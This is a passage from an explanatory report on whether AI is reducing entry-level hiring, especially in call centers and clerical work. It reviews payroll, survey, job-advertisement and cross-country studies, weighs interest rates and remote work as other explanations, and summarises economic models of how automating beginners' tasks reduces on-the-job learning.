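Firm size also mattered. Among large firms in information industries, 43 percent expected to hire fewer beginners. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives, who expected AI to reduce total employment only slightly in the near term. Here too, larger companies planned deeper cuts to routine clerical positions.

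These answers are all predictions, and they give the direction of a change but not its size. The German survey also defined entry-level employees as people starting work in their field, for example after vocational training or a degree, so managers may not have been thinking of a cashier who moves into office work with neither.

### Entry-level jobs that ask for experience

If companies give the simple tasks to AI and keep the hard ones for people, the remaining entry-level jobs should demand more of applicants. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, looked for this in job advertisements for its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*. In the quarter of US occupations most exposed to AI, 52 percent of the new skills in entry-level postings were skills, such as people management and mentoring, that employers had previously sought almost only in experienced workers. In the least exposed quarter, the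 figure was 7 percent.

PwC also divided the highly exposed entry-level roles by whether they had acquired many of these senior skills. Between 2019 and 2025, postings grew by 35 percent for the roles that had and fell by 10 percent for the others. There may therefore be more openings than before for people who already have the skills and fewer for people who hope to learn them on the job.

Part of the gap between 35 percent growth and a 10 percent decline may come from PwC's definitions. PwC counts a skill as new to an occupation if entry-level postings mentioned it more than 10 times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. An occupation with more postings will have more mentions of almost every skill, so fast-growing occupations can pass this test more easily even if the typical job has not changed.

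PwC's method could also miss the most direct way employers raise requirements, which is to ask for more experience. PwC counts postings that ask for up to two years' experience as early-career jobs. If an insurer starts asking for three, its posting drops out of that category, and the change looks like a fall in entry-level postings instead of a stricter requirement. PwC warns against concluding that AI caused the slower growth of early-career postings in highly exposed occupations. Lichtenberg reports that the total number of early-career postings in PwC's international data still rose from 7.3 million in 2018 to about 11 million in 2025.

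Many of PwC's examples, such as junior data analysts, are graduate jobs. CX Network's *Organizations paying more to hire service agents despite AI-driven restructuring* covers customer service, using findings from the pay-data company Payscale. In three types of service job, employers paid new hires more than existing staff. Payscale attributes this to AI handling routine requests, which leaves employers competing for a small pool of applicants with stronger technical skills who can deal with complaints and complex problems.

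Higher requirements reduce openings for beginners even further than in the earlier example. Suppose 20 of the 30 people the call center normally hires have no experience and 10 do. When AI reduces first-year hiring to 19, the company may still want 10 experienced recruits for the difficult calls. It would then hire only nine beginners, less than half the usual number, even though its total staff had fallen by just 11 percent.

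### What is happening in call centers

Customer service is the largest test of this reasoning so far. US customer service representatives held about 2.8 million jobs in 2024, 17 percent of them in retail and 12 percent in insurance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Richmond writes that AI may already be able to do almost all of a remote representative's tasks, and that many customers still prefer to talk to a person.

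Companies are using it more narrowly than that. In September 2026 the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 announced an AI voice agent for selected broadband faults. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) reports that these faults make up a small share of the company's calls and that customers can still reach a human adviser. The article also describes workers elsewhere who have more time for customers because of AI, and others who spend time correcting AI-written notes.

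Some companies have already cut staff. In July 2026 Uber laid off about 10 percent of its customer-service team (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). According to the news agency story *Uber cuts 10% customer service jobs in AI shift* (2026), this was the first time Uber had directly linked job cuts to its AI strategy, although it was also reorganizing the division and moving remote employees to central offices.

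Other firms have begun rehiring after their AI systems fell short of expectations. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names the payments company Klarna, which had relied on a customer-service chatbot, and the carmaker Ford, which had used AI in quality control.

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 customer-service leaders, of whom only 21 percent had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. The organizations that made cuts shrank their workforce by 16.7 percent on average. If all the organizations surveyed were the same size, that would be 3.5 percent of all their agents. But where half the staff leave every year, an employer can shrink by 16.7 percent without layoffs by hiring a third fewer people.

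US job advertisements also point to weak hiring. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* cites data from the job site Indeed showing customer-service postings about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings in general were above theirs. Pay growth in customer service has stalled since May 2025. That stall and Payscale's finding could both be true if employers pay a few skilled recruits well and give everyone else small raises.

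Employment in customer contact appears to be falling. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* reports that CMP Research counted about 2.6 million US frontline customer-contact workers in 2025, over 218,000 (roughly 8 percent) fewer than the year before. Simple AI sells software that answers calls, so it has an interest in making the decline look inevitable, and the count does not separate jobs lost to AI from those lost to other causes, such as moving work abroad.

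The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-center employment grew in line with other office and administrative work until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slump in office work therefore cannot explain the change, though other developments specific to call centers could, such as customers switching to apps and websites. The pattern also varies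 by country, and The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry is still expanding.

Operators expect AI to save them money. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. TP, one of the largest call-center companies, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. A 5.3 percent fall in employment is small compared with a forecast cost cut of up to 50 percent, which suggests that either most of the effect is still to come or the forecasts are too optimistic.

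Revelio Labs also tracked where call-center workers in middle-income countries go when they change jobs. Only 10.8 percent of those who move reach technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product) or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures may understate how far a call-center job could take someone who left by choice, because some of these workers may have lost their jobs and taken the first offer they could find. But if the low figure is typical, most workers in these countries benefit from call-center jobs mainly through the wage, rather than as a step to a better job.

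## Whether AI explains the fall in entry-level hiring

Call-center employment has fallen since AI chatbots spread, but evidence from one industry cannot show whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring more widely. Economists have looked for a wider effect in payroll records, government registers, household surveys and job advertisements. Most of the US studies find that young workers' job prospects have worsened in occupations highly exposed to AI. The studies differ on how much of the decline AI caused, and few directly measure outcomes for workers without degrees.

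### What the payroll records show

The best-known estimate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 ratings of what language models can do, and counted the workers of each age in each group.

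Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups had 89 at the end. They would have had 110 if they had grown as fast as the other groups, so the shortfall was 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15 percent.

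This shortfall overstates the number of jobs lost, because almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Suppose a 23-year-old who would have become a customer-service representative becomes a nursing aide instead. She lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group, so she widens the gap twice even though she has a job. The two most exposed groups started with about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25. Their decline removed about 6 percent of all jobs held at that age, and growth elsewhere replaced roughly two-thirds of those, so total employment in the age group fell by 1.9 percent. The replacement jobs may still be worse places to start. In the Brookings data described earlier, personal care aides moved up about half as often as retail salespeople.

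Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at these firms rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew about 10 percent.

Since 2022, firms have hired less and workers have left their jobs less often. Hiring fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Young workers' departures from the most exposed occupations fell about as much as they did elsewhere, or more, so layoffs cannot explain why employment in exposed occupations fell relative to others. Base pay changed little by comparison. Newcomers therefore bore most of the adjustment, as in the example of the shrinking call center.

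The type of AI use also mattered. The Stanford economists used Anthropic's data to compare occupations on automation, complementary use and total use. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation (a typical difference between occupations) was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25, 4 percent lower growth at 26 to 30 and almost no difference after 40. More complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties.

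This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously reduce hiring more in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. But occupations with many easily automated tasks may have been declining anyway. Before generative AI, government projections already implied job losses in the administrative and professional cluster.

In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), the economist Tucker found a similar decline in US Census Bureau records, which cover industries in each state but do not identify occupations. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but it was now a share of a smaller workforce, as in the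 second year of the call-center example.

The effect may be smaller nationally than in ADP's payroll figures. The firms in ADP's sample are larger than typical firms and include too few retailers, restaurants and hotels. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the sample grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, the difference was only 2 points and could have been due to chance. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services and differed most in education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the gap between the two sources.

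### Exposed jobs that few graduates do

The age range of 22 to 25 suits a study of graduates, many of whom are then in their first full-time job. A worker who left school at 18 may already have been working for several years by that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar decline at ages 18 to 21, though the sample is smaller and the figures fluctuate more.

They also looked separately at occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees. Employment of young workers in these occupations grew overall but fell in the occupations most exposed to AI. The gap between more and less exposed occupations was visible among workers up to age 30, while in the whole sample it was much clearer at ages 22 to 25 than at older ages. The three economists suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. One possible reason is that a customer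 service representative with five years' experience still spends much of her day on the same kinds of calls as a beginner, while an experienced lawyer does different work from a junior one.

This payroll finding bears most closely on whether low-skilled workers can still move up, but it is less secure than the main result. It comes from comparing trends, without adjusting for remote work or other explanations. It also groups workers by the education level of their occupation rather than their own, so it includes a representative with a degree and leaves out a programmer without one.

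Adjusting for education also changes the main estimate the most. In firms that ADP served continuously from 2018, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the Stanford economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference fell to 9 points, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance.

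The lower figure could be closer to the truth if something other than AI hurt young people in graduate jobs. For example, the pandemic disrupted their education, and employers may have found them less prepared. The higher figure could be closer if AI is best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, an occupation's share of graduates partly measures what AI can do, and holding that share constant removes some of AI's real effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

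Disrupted college education is a poor explanation for the losses in AI-exposed jobs that few graduates do. If it were the only cause, jobs of this kind should have fared about equally well whether or not they were exposed to AI. Customer service and clerical work are therefore a useful test of the AI explanation, though most of the public argument has been about graduates.

### A direct measure of workers without degrees

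The most direct evidence comes from *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026). The paper uses data up to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, which records each person's education as well as occupation.

The economists split the work of each occupation into small tasks, about 99,000 in total, and had AI models from three companies rate how much of each task AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to today's AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. They then compared employment changes from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026 across occupations whose exposure to AI had risen by different amounts, adjusting for workers' age, sex, race, education and region.

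Total employment did not clearly fall in the occupations where exposure to AI rose most. But each standard deviation of extra exposure, about 12 points on a 100-point scale, was associated with an 8 percent fall in the number of workers under 30. The fall was between 9 and 10 percent for young workers without a bachelor's degree and about 3 percent for young graduates. The estimate for graduates is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the figure for non-graduates. These comparisons adjust for differences in education between occupations, so they are also evidence that education does not explain the whole decline.

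The number of young workers without degrees fell by about 15 percent on average in the most exposed quarter of occupations, while it rose by about 2 percent in the least exposed quarter. Applying the calculation used for the payroll data to these figures gives a shortfall of about 17 percent.

The losses were largest in jobs on the cashier's route described in the first section. Customer-service representatives accounted for 35 percent of the loss of young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Secretaries and administrative assistants, human resources workers, management analysts and bookkeeping clerks followed, at 5 to 8 percent each. Computer and mathematical occupations contributed only about 2 percent of the estimated decline among workers under 30, although their exposure rose the most.

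Unemployment did not rise among young people who had last worked in these occupations, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer of them, not dismissing more. Dominski and colleagues also linked people's answers from one month to the next and found that fewer young workers without degrees entered exposed occupations. Most of the drop was in people who had been out of work. Among all workers under 30, the number moving in from other occupations did not change.

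If that last result is right, an unemployed 20-year-old has lost more of her chance of an office job than a working cashier has. But the monthly samples are small, and the researchers treat these figures as less precise than their main results. The result also does not show how many of the moves from other occupations were from low-paid work.

The number of college graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations rose, so the workforce became older and more educated. This fits the earlier evidence that employers are asking more of applicants for the jobs that remain. However, unemployment also rose among graduates who had worked in these occupations, so they did not simply replace younger workers.

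About half of the estimated decline for young non-graduates comes from occupations where exposure to AI rose less than average. Registered nursing, for example, contributes as much to the estimate as customer service, because the number of young nurses without bachelor's degrees grew. A young person who chose nursing over office work would make AI look harmful in this comparison even if she was better off.

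The estimate also depends heavily on recent data. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 show declines of 3 to 5 percent for all workers under 30, while the 8 percent figure comes from two quarters in 2026. AI agents were coming into use then, so the timing is consistent with AI as a cause, but two quarters are too few to rule out another cause.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the same survey to compare workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, and its results depend heavily on the method. In national totals, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by about 12 percent relative to the other groups. When the paper gives equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, the decline is about 2 percent and could be due to chance.

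Most other studies compare age groups or levels of seniority and leave out workers' education. Meng and Chen cite one exception, by Ozimek and Goldschlag, who found weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees. The evidence that AI is already making it harder for workers without degrees to move up therefore comes mainly from one survey analysis and the payroll trends in jobs that few graduates do.

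### Interest rates and the decline before ChatGPT

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand, so they hire fewer people. Frank and colleagues documented a decline in jobs exposed to AI that began before ChatGPT's release (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026).

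Job advertisements raise the same doubt. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. If companies were replacing beginners with AI, junior advertisements should have fallen more than senior ones. But advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, since a company may advertise a position and fill it with someone older.

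Sweden helps separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates because its central bank raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, studied 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements. After the rate rise, advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to other occupations. They fell by about another 6 percent after ChatGPT's release, but that further drop could have been chance. With a different measure of exposure, more of the decline came after ChatGPT's release.

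The same researchers found a different pattern in Swedish employment records. By early 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers, while employment of workers over 50 had risen 1.3 percent. Most of this gap opened in 2024 and 2025. Örebro University, where several of the researchers work, reports that the decline among young people was especially clear in software development and customer service. The researchers conclude that higher interest rates explain most of the fall in advertisements, while AI may have changed who gets the jobs. They acknowledge that Swedish law, which gives longer-serving employees more protection from redundancy, could also explain part of the age difference.

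The Stanford economists reply that the US occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. Holding sensitivity to rates constant left their estimate at 18 points. This check is limited because its measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020, mainly reflects goods-producing industries and does not distinguish young workers from older ones. The timing is more persuasive, because the gap kept widening for years after rates first rose, including while they were falling.

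Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025. Rate changes do not seem to explain the sudden fall in hiring in the industries most exposed to AI. But that fall began almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganized their work around it. Some employers may have hired less because they anticipated AI's effects, or something else may have started the decline.

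The earlier decline could also have been the end of a pandemic boom. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when many office workers could work from home and restaurants were closed. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, then lost that gain by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points more. The end of the boom can explain the first part of the fall, but it doesn't explain well why the decline continued far below the level of 2018 and 2019.

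In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that, after allowing for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline among young workers in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, so they now attribute at least part of the earlier fall to causes other than AI. In their August revision, they reported that these estimates had become more sensitive to how they processed the data.

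AI is a more plausible cause of the decline since 2024 than of the weak hiring of 2022 and 2023, because employers needed time to adopt it and the systems of 2024 could do far more than those of 2022. The Swedish employment records and the survey results for 2026 show a similar acceleration.

Apart from timing, earlier recessions give another reason to doubt that AI explains the fall. Meng and Chen applied today's AI exposure scores to US industry records from around the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09. Young workers' relative employment in exposed industries fell by about 15 percent in the first downturn and 18 percent in the second, compared with about 16 percent recently. Language models did not exist during either downturn, so ordinary weak hiring can produce a gap of this size. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier downturns, whereas this time their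 employment seems to have held steady or risen slightly.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. Managers find it harder to supervise a beginner who works at home, and the beginner learns less from colleagues, so companies that went remote have a reason to prefer experienced people. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the ones that AI can help with. The two economists ranked 683 occupations on both measures and found a correlation of 0.77.

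Researchers studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They first looked at AI exposure and suitability for remote work separately. An increase in an occupation's AI exposure from well below average to well above it predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The same increase in suitability for remote work predicted a fall of about the same size.

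They then put both measures into one analysis, which in effect compares occupations that are similar on one measure but different on the other. Bank tellers, for example, are highly exposed to AI but usually work at a counter, while therapists are less exposed to AI but can see clients by video. The effect of remote work barely changed, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors than other firms with similar exposure to AI and remote work.

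Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work explained little of the decline in the payroll data. Allowing for it reduced their estimate from 18 points to between 15 and 17, and the decline also appeared in occupations that people cannot do from home. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young workers' share of new hires. They suspect that the results differ because the two studies use different data. Lambert and Schindler identify juniors largely from job titles and work histories in online résumés, most of them from LinkedIn, while the payroll records give each worker's age.

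Workers without degrees are probably less likely to have detailed LinkedIn profiles, so the résumé data are less reliable for cashiers and clerks. The junior share of hires can also fall because a company increases its senior hiring, even if it hires as many beginners as before.

Dominski and colleagues used survey questions about how often people worked from home to test whether remote work explains the decline. When they held the change in remote work constant, the decline among workers under 30 was almost as large as before. When they also held constant how common remote work was in each occupation, the decline shrank by up to about half and became less certain. The table shows their results beside those from the payroll data. The sizes in the two columns are not comparable, because the payroll figures compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, while the survey figures are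 for one standard deviation of extra exposure.

| Held constant | Payroll data, ages 22–25 (decline in percentage points) | Survey data, under 30 (decline in percent) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No additional factor | 18 | 8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | – |
| Remote work | 15 to 17 | 4 to 8 |
| Share of graduates | 9 | Included in every estimate |
| All three factors | 8 | – |

With all three factors held constant, the payroll estimate could be due to chance. AI may still have had an effect, because adjusting for each factor may also remove some of AI's influence. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that companies that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

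Remote work is least convincing as an explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring in clerical jobs that people do on site. Tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are highly exposed to AI, and their work is unsuitable for doing at home under the classification used in the payroll study. In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues found no extra fall in job advertisements after ChatGPT's release for exposed jobs that people could do remotely, but a fall of about 21 percent for those they could not. Customer service is harder to judge, since many representatives can work from home and supervisors may be reluctant to train beginners remotely.

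### Evidence from other countries

If AI were the main cause, employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI should also be falling in other countries that use it heavily. Norway is one of the heaviest users in the world, but *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found no clear decline in young employment across the most exposed fifth of occupations, using records of all private-sector employment up to February 2026. Young employment had fallen in a few exposed occupations, such as software development. The youngest group in the study covers ages 21 to 30, so a smaller fall among beginners might not show up.

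A separate Norwegian study, by Facius and Iacono, found a small decline among young workers that could have been due to chance. Iacono told NTNU, a Norwegian university, that it was "simply too early to tell" whether the effect would grow. Researchers in Finland found no effect, even when they used the Stanford economists' method.

Denmark provides a more direct test because researchers there know which workplaces use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) combined surveys of AI use with government records of earnings and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Young Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI lost ground, much as in the United States, but according to Hernæs and Kostøl's summary, workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

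This is stronger evidence against AI as the cause than a comparison of occupations. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the losses should be larger at employers that had introduced chatbots. But the result covers only the first two years, before much of the decline in the US survey data. Employers that adopt AI may also be growing for other reasons, which could hide its effect. And a company could count as a non-adopter even if it stopped hiring beginners because it expected to automate their work later.

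The Harvard working paper described earlier found the opposite in the United States, where companies that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. The Stanford economists could not compare adopters with other companies because ADP removes firms' identities. They compared states instead and found that declines among exposed young workers were largest in the states where people used Claude most.

*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the International Monetary Fund, finds that the spread of AI skills is associated with lower employment in occupations where exposure is high and AI is less likely to complement workers. The German government blames a weak economy for the country's shortage of entry-level jobs in information technology, according to heise online's *Federal Government*. That fits the survey of German managers in the previous section, in which firms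 with falling revenue were the most likely to expect AI to reduce their entry-level hiring.

### Rising unemployment among less exposed workers

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues against AI as the main cause of weak hiring. Young graduates work in occupations much more exposed to AI than those of young people without degrees. On the institute's exposure scale, where zero is the average for all occupations, graduates aged 22 to 27 score 1.00 and non-graduates of the same age score −0.61. If AI were the main cause, graduates should have fared worse. But unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years, and their employment rates also moved together.

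Much of the rise in youth unemployment therefore probably has a broader cause than AI. The obvious candidate is the general slowdown in hiring, because people entering the labor market suffer most when employers hire less and existing employees stay in their jobs.

The comparison is less informative about gateway jobs. Young non-graduates have low average exposure to AI because many of them work in kitchens, warehouses and construction, yet they are more likely than young graduates to work in office support (11.8 percent against 9.9 percent) and sales (11.4 percent against 7.9 percent). AI could close off some of those office jobs without raising non-graduates' unemployment faster than graduates', particularly if the people shut out found work in restaurants or hospitals. They would count as employed, even if their new jobs offered less chance of moving up.

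The institute's data also show that office and administrative employment was 2.9 percent higher in the year to March 2026 than three years earlier. That rules out a collapse in office work, but the figure covers workers of every age and level of education. It could be consistent with the decline that Dominski and colleagues found among young non-graduates if employers were filling more of these jobs with older workers and graduates.

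## What entry-level work teaches, and what is lost without it

A young person who cannot find office work may still get a job in a restaurant or a hospital. How much she loses depends partly on what the office job would have taught her. Several economists have recently modeled what happens to workers' skills when machines take over beginners' tasks. They were mostly thinking of professions such as law and finance, so it is less clear how well their models apply to supermarkets or call centers.

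### Paying for training with routine work

In many first jobs, the beginner accepts less pay than her routine work is worth, and the employer teaches her in return. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, described the employer's side in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026): "I'm going to pay you less than how much you produce."

Employers have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere because, as the economist Gary Becker argued, a competitor can hire the worker away once she is trained. Routine work helps pay for that training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts and so recover the cost of training her before she is likely to leave.

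In principle, the beginner could borrow to pay for the training herself. But if she stopped repaying the loan, the bank could not take back what she had learned at work the way it can take back a house. It would also struggle to check whether she had learned anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cashier earning $2,600 a month moves to a call center at the same wage. For three months she answers routine calls worth $3,000 a month to her employer, and a supervisor spends time worth $400 a month helping her. The employer breaks even, and by the end of the three months she can do work worth $3,600 a month.

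Then AI takes over most of the routine calls, and a trainee's work is worth only $1,000 a month. Training her now costs the employer $2,000 a month, or $6,000 in total. Once trained, she would still produce $1,000 a month more than she did as a cashier, so the training would pay for itself in six months. But if the employer keeps her wage at $2,600 to recover its money, another call center can offer her $3,500. She could offer to train for $600 a month, but that would be below the minimum wage and wouldn't cover her rent, so nobody pays for the training even though it is worth more than it costs.

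In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, doubts that junior work was ever worth much. He points out that partners in law firms often had to redo it. He thinks firms hired juniors to turn them into seniors, and that the juniors' output only helped offset the cost. If he is right, a law firm still has a reason to train people after AI takes over the routine work, although training becomes more expensive.

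### Fewer places with the best teachers

Beginners can learn less even if just as many of them have jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each working expert needs several novices, and each novice picks up the tacit knowledge of the expert she works for. Novices accept lower pay to work for a better expert. But wages cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

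Suppose such an economy has six novices, and its three best experts have skill levels of 10, 8 and 6. If each expert needs three novices, the top two hire everyone. Three novices reach a skill of 10 and three reach 8, for an average of 9. Then machines take over a third of the novices' work, so each expert needs only two. The third expert can now hire the remaining two novices and start producing. All six novices still have jobs, but two of them learn from the weakest of the three experts, and the average skill of the six falls to 8.

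Output rises at first, because the machines do the routine work better than novices and an additional expert is producing. The damage comes later, when the novices become the next generation's teachers. If each expert's work consists of N tasks and machines can do I of them, the expert hires N − I novices. In the long run, output is multiplied in each period by

growth factor = (N − I)^θ,

where θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

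Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5, which gives growth of 30 percent per period. If machines take over another 0.5 tasks, growth falls to 10 percent. If those machines are twice as productive as novices, output is at first 68 percent higher than without the new automation, but the advantage is gone after three periods, and after four output is 16 percent lower. Judging by the discount rate, a period lasts about ten years. Ide chose these numbers to show how the model works, not to make a forecast.

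Experts in this model may automate too much because novices cannot pay them enough to be taken on instead. A place with a top expert might be worth a great deal to a novice over her career, but she can offer only her labor in exchange, and automation makes that labor less valuable. Ide finds that automation lowers total welfare if people put enough weight on the future. For ordinary jobs, the problem could start sooner than in the model, because the legal minimum wage is well above zero and novices cannot accept less in exchange for training.

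But if machines need much less supervision than novices do, a top expert can take on more projects and may hire more novices in total. New kinds of work that require people have a similar effect. Some routine tasks also teach nothing, so automating them doesn't harm learning. For example, a representative probably learns little from copying an address from one screen to another.

Nobody has yet tracked whether AI is moving beginners to weaker teachers. Ide cites news reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and studies of how much a first employer matters in general. In Spanish records, young workers who happened to start at larger firms had persistently higher earnings. At a large US company, younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. This evidence makes the mechanism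 plausible but does not show that AI is having this effect.

### Fewer tasks to learn from

People also learn by doing tasks, whoever is teaching them. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, assume that workers learn faster when they do a wider range of tasks. They line up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Machines do the tasks up to a point τ*, and workers do the rest, up to the last task, f. Workers' skill then grows each year at the rate

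φ = δ(f − τ*),

where δ measures how much they learn from each task. Suppose there are 15 tasks, machines do five of them and δ is 0.002. Workers do ten tasks, and their skill grows by 2 percent a year. If machines take over five more tasks, it grows by 1 percent.

The average skill of the workforce also depends on how quickly experienced people leave. Let χ be the share of workers who leave each year, and suppose that newcomers with a skill of 1 replace them. In a simplified version of the model without managers, which Afrouzi and colleagues presented in summer 2026, average skill X changes each year by

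φX − χ(X − 1).

The first part is what workers learn during the year. The second is what the workforce loses when newcomers replace people of average skill. The two parts balance when

X = χ / (χ − φ).

If χ is 0.04, so that people work for 25 years on average, and the learning rate φ is 0.02, average skill settles at 2, including 1 unit gained on the job. If automation cuts φ to 0.01, average skill settles at 1.33, including a third of a unit gained on the job. Halving the learning rate therefore reduces the skill workers gain on the job by two-thirds.

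The decline is slow because people keep the skills they already have. Average skill is still 1.83 ten years after the learning rate halves, and half of the eventual loss takes about 23 years to appear. An employer that automated beginners' tasks would see the savings at once but might not notice a shortage of experienced workers until long afterwards.

New tasks have the opposite effect. An insurer that automated its billing calls might, for instance, start phoning customers before a storm to check that they have enough cover. In the full model, managers use the same technology to create new tasks, so cheaper AI can increase f as well as τ*. If machines do ten of the 15 tasks in the example, but managers add five new ones for people, workers are back to ten tasks and their skill again grows by 2 percent a year.

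Employers in the model ignore their effect on learning because workers can use their skills at any firm in the industry, and each firm is too small to change how quickly the industry's workers learn. In Ide's model, a novice can accept lower pay in return for a better teacher. That would not help here, because one worker's pay cut is too small to change a firm's decision to automate.

### Two possible outcomes

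If learning on the job matters enough, the same technology at the same price can lead to two different economies. In one, skilled workers are plentiful and cheap to hire, so firms leave many tasks to people, who keep learning from them. In the other, workers have learned little, so skilled ones are scarce and expensive. Firms then automate more, which leaves people even fewer tasks to learn from. When learning matters less, only one outcome is possible.

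Afrouzi and colleagues find that total output and workers' lifetime welfare are higher in the economy with more learning. Firms' profits are almost the same in both, because the gains from automation roughly make up for the smaller number of tasks, so employers would have little reason to try to escape the worse outcome. In the summer version, where the economy ends up depends on its workers' initial skills. A temporary loss of entry-level work could then do permanent damage if it reduced skills enough to move the economy from one path to the other.

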